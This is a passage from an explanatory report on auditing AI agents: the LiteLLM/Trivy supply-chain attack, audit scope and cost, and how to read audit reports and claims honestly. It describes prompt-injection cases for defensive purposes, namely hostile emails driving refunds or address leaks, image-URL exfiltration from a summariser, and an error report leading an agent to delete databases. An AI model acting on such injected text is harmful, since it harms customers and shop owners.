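The configuration check would have been the easiest way to prevent the attack, and LiteLLM has since added zizmor, a tool that performs it. After the attack, the company also compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found that they matched.

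### Three ways an audit report can mislead

An audit report can be false. For example, the shop's auditor might write that 25 large refunds had approvals without ever opening the payment records. The allegations against Delve give reason to worry that LiteLLM's earlier reports were false, but nobody has established that they were. The break-in isn't evidence of it either, because attackers can break into a company that had an honest audit.

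A report can also be true but have the wrong scope for the reader's purpose. LiteLLM offers both a cloud service and a package that customers install themselves. An auditor could have examined the cloud service thoroughly without looking at how the company published the package. This would fit what happened, since the attack compromised the package but not the cloud service. Alternatively, the report could have covered the publishing pipeline but included no control on who could read the pipeline's credentials. Confirming either explanation would require the system description and list of controls in LiteLLM's report.

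Finally, an accurate report can go out of date. Trivy 0.69.4 didn't exist until March 19, so no auditor could have detected it earlier. But the weaknesses that let the malicious scanner reach the credentials may have existed before then. Dholakia and Jaff don't say when LiteLLM first ran an unpinned scanner beside its publishing credentials. If the pipeline already worked that way during the audit period, the auditor either missed the weakness or had no reason to look for it.

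The evidence therefore supports the third explanation for the malicious version of Trivy, but doesn't settle why LiteLLM's certification failed to reveal the weakness in its pipeline. If the auditor worked honestly, the most plausible reason is that the audit had the wrong scope. A customer with the full report could have checked its scope and dates, but would have had much more trouble telling whether the report was false, because fabricated test results can look just like real ones.

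## Which does a deployment need, and how should an audit report be read?

A team deploying an agent often needs only a checklist and some adversarial tests if no one else will rely on the result. A formal outside audit is worth paying for when other people have to rely on the result, or when the agent could do so much damage that the team shouldn't trust its own judgement alone.

### What decides the choice

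The shop's engineers can check the refund limit in the payment settings themselves. The retail chain can't, and it knows that the shop wants its business, so it has more use for an outside opinion. Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI developers. They think a lighter audit may be enough when a wrong conclusion would do little harm, and a deeper one may be appropriate when the company has strong incentives to cut corners.

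The choice between a checklist and a formal audit depends more on the possible harm than on the size of the company. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Department of Defense explains that it chooses between self-assessment and outside certification according to the work and the information involved, whatever the contractor's size. A team deploying an agent should also consider whether it could undo the harm. A shop can absorb a wrongly paid $200 refund, but it can't retrieve a home address that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

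A system that changes often needs more than a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance, an extra review after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings and behaviour. The Defense Department requires only a yearly affirmation of compliance from a contractor that adds equipment within the assessed boundary, but it may require a new assessment after a significant change to the architecture or boundary. By analogy, adding a second mail server for the support agent would not require a new audit, but giving the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses probably would.

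A contract or law can require an outside opinion even when the risk is low, and customers may insist on one when the law doesn't. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended third-party assessments in July but kept self-assessments. In September it told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirement from existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Yet MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23.3% of the main contractors in a survey said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided. Redspin, which ran the survey, is an assessment firm and so has an interest in the result.

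### What each option costs

The Defense Department's estimates provide the best comparison because they cover both a self-assessment and an outside certification of a small company against the same 110 requirements. The available figures for AI certificates come from businesses with an interest in them. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* gives a consultant's account of client projects, and Schellman and Fin give timetables for AIUC-1.

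| Option | Cost | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment against the 110 requirements | $34,277 | 140 hours for the company and its IT provider | Government estimate |
| Outside certification against the same requirements | $101,752 | 298 hours for the company and its IT provider, 120 for the assessors | Government estimate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | $35,000 for a company with two other ISO certificates, $70,000 to $90,000 for a similar one without | No reliable figure | Vendor's anecdotes, probably in Australian dollars |
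| SOC 2 Type II report | No reliable figure | At least the period that the report covers | Follows from the type of report |
| AIUC-1 certificate | No reliable figure | 4 to 8 weeks (Schellman) or 4 to 10 weeks (Fin) | Vendors' figures |
| Adversarial test of an agent | No reliable figure | Depends on the number of attacks | None |

The assessors' fee is $31,234, less than a third of the cost of outside certification. Most of the rest pays for the company's director and IT provider to gather evidence and work with the assessors. A company that budgets only for the auditor's fee could therefore run short. The Defense Department's rate for assessors, about $260 an hour, also gives a rough estimate of the cost of testing. At that rate, one tester working ten eight-hour days would cost about $21,000.

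The government estimates leave out the cost of meeting the requirements and assume that the company passes on the first attempt, so actual bills can be much higher. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a congressional hearing that he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any necessary fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

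The US Small Business Administration's estimates are even higher, at $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* describes the larger figure as the cost of compliance, so both probably include building the controls. If so, a company that chooses self-assessment still pays for most of the work.

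An outside assessment may also require a wait. SmallGovCon cites a government statement that only about 100 approved assessors would serve more than 120,000 small businesses.

### Three deployments

An internal meeting-notes summariser that can't call any tools usually needs only a checklist and a short test. Hostile text in a note could produce a misleading summary, but the model can't pay anyone or send email. The checklist should still cover who can read each summary and whether the page that displays it loads images from outside addresses. If it does, a hostile note could make the model write an image address that contains confidential text, and the reader's browser would send that text to the attacker. The team should repeat the checklist before giving the summariser any tools.

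The support agent needs more, because strangers write the text it reads and it can pay out money. The shop should complete a checklist, cap total refunds, and test the agent with hostile emails before launch and after each model change. Without a cap, refunding $200 for each of 10,000 emails a month could in theory cost $2 million a month. A cap of $1,000 a day would limit the loss to about $30,000 a month. With the cap, refund losses alone would hardly justify a $100,000 audit, but the retail chain's business or the risk to customers' addresses might.

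An agent that can change production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on, needs an independent examination even if no customer asks for one. If an online shop lets an agent restart servers, edit settings and delete databases, one hostile line in an error report could lead the agent to take the whole shop offline. The shop could also lose data permanently if its backups failed.

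The team should reduce this risk without waiting for an audit. It can remove the agent's permission to delete, keep backups and logs where the agent can't reach them, and practise restoring the data. Examiners should then attack the agent in an isolated copy of the system. An internal audit team could do this if none of its members built or run the agent. If customers will rely on the conclusion, the examiners should come from outside the company. A company that runs both agents and can afford only one audit should normally audit this one.

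### Why the checklist usually comes first

At the start of an AIUC-1 engagement, Sensiba defines the agent it will assess, reviews the system's architecture, establishes what evidence it needs and identifies initial gaps. A shop that has worked through a checklist can hand over a list of tools, a diagram of where customers' text goes, and a record of who is responsible for each control and where the records are kept. It will also have found simple problems, such as the missing cap on refunds. If engineers fix these before the auditor arrives, the shop doesn't have to pay someone to find, report and retest them.

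The auditor can reuse the evidence behind the answers after checking it. The auditor can use the creation dates of the last three keys after confirming them in the system that stores the keys. The script that attempts a $201 refund is also useful, though the auditor should read the code and add a refund in pounds. The team leader's memory of setting up the shutdown procedure is not enough, so the auditor would watch the team shut down a test copy.

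The auditor has to do some of the work independently, because the shop's list of agents may omit the warehouse copy and its engineers have already seen the hostile emails they tested with.

Outside review can also come before the checklist. After a suspected break-in, an outside investigation shouldn't wait for the team to finish a checklist. A team that knows little about prompt injection may learn more from a day with an experienced tester than from checklist questions it doesn't know enough to answer.

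### How to read an audit report

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list in *Audit Cards* what readers need to know about an evaluation: who did it, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 0 to 2 for how fully each covered these points. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment.

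The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. Developers wrote many of the reports about their own models, so reports by hired auditors may disclose more. Readers may still need to ask about access and money.

The following report on the support agent is invented:

> We examined the shop's customer-support agent from September 7 to 18, 2026. We sent it 300 hostile emails, and none led to an unauthorised action. The agent met all 12 AISVS 1.0 requirements that we selected with the shop. We consider its resistance to prompt injection strong. Our work covered the email filter, the language model and outgoing replies in the shop's test environment. Payment functions were out of scope.

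The retail chain could check it point by point.

| What to look for | What this report gives | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "Customer-support agent" | Which model, instructions and settings did you test, and does the live agent match them? |
| Dates | September 7 to 18 | What has the shop changed since then? |
| Criteria | 12 of the 191 AISVS requirements | Which 12, and why those? |
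| Access | Nothing | Could you read the code, settings and logs? |
| Tests run | 300 hostile emails | How many different attacks were there, and what counted as an unauthorised action? |
| Exceptions found | None | Did any attack work before the shop made repairs? |
| Exclusions | Payment functions | Did you test the order database, which the report doesn't mention? |
| Who paid | Nothing | Who chose and paid you, and do you do other work for the shop? |
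| Events that end its validity | Nothing | Which changes would require new tests? |

The exclusion in the last sentence undermines the favourable result. If the testers disconnected the refund tool, no email could have produced a refund, even from an agent with no defences. The auditor's list of what it covered also omits the order database, so the testers may never have tried to obtain another customer's address. The retail chain can conclude only that 300 emails didn't make the agent send any reply the auditor would have counted as unauthorised. The true success rate of such attacks could still be about 1%, or higher if many of the emails were near-copies.

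The test logs may contain better evidence than the report. If the model could still request refunds and the test environment discarded the requests, the logs would show whether any hostile email prompted one. A log without such requests would be some evidence that the model resists these attacks, but it wouldn't show whether the payment code enforces its limit. The retail chain could ask for the logs and for a further test with the refund tool connected to a fake payment service, which would be much less work than a new audit.

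The same questions apply to a certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer will use. He also advises asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Few readers will know when a report has expired unless the auditor tells them. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming events that would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model, changed components or a new use. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. For the support agent, the auditor could write, "This conclusion lapses if the shop changes the model, its instructions, its filter or its tools."

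### What a team can truthfully claim

After completing the eight-item checklist, the shop could truthfully write:

> On September 21, 2026, our engineers reviewed the support agent against eight items based on OWASP's AISVS. They answered "yes" to seven, but nothing yet caps total refunds. No outside party has verified these answers.

Shorter claims are easier to overstate.

| Truthful | Overstated | What is wrong with the second version |
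|---|---|---|
| "We completed a self-assessment with a consultant's help." | "An independent firm assessed our agent." | The consultant helped the shop answer and did not examine it independently |
| "In June, none of 50 published attack emails produced a refund." | "Our agent is immune to prompt injection." | Fifty failed attacks can't rule out a successful one |
| "We use OWASP's agentic top ten in our design reviews." | "Our agent is OWASP certified." | OWASP doesn't certify products |
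| "We have a shutdown procedure but haven't tested it." | "We can shut the agent down at once." | Nobody has checked that it works |

Squire Patton Boggs' *Navigating DoD's CMMC Program* says that a defence contractor may hire a consultant to help with a basic self-assessment, but that the result is still a self-assessment and doesn't lead to a certification.

According to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, a contractor that misrepresents its status could lose its contract or face a claim under the False Claims Act. A retail chain that relied on a false statement might likewise have grounds to end its contract with the shop.

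Even a truthful statement should include a date. If the shop replaces the model in October, it should remove the June test result from its website or add that the test covered an older version.
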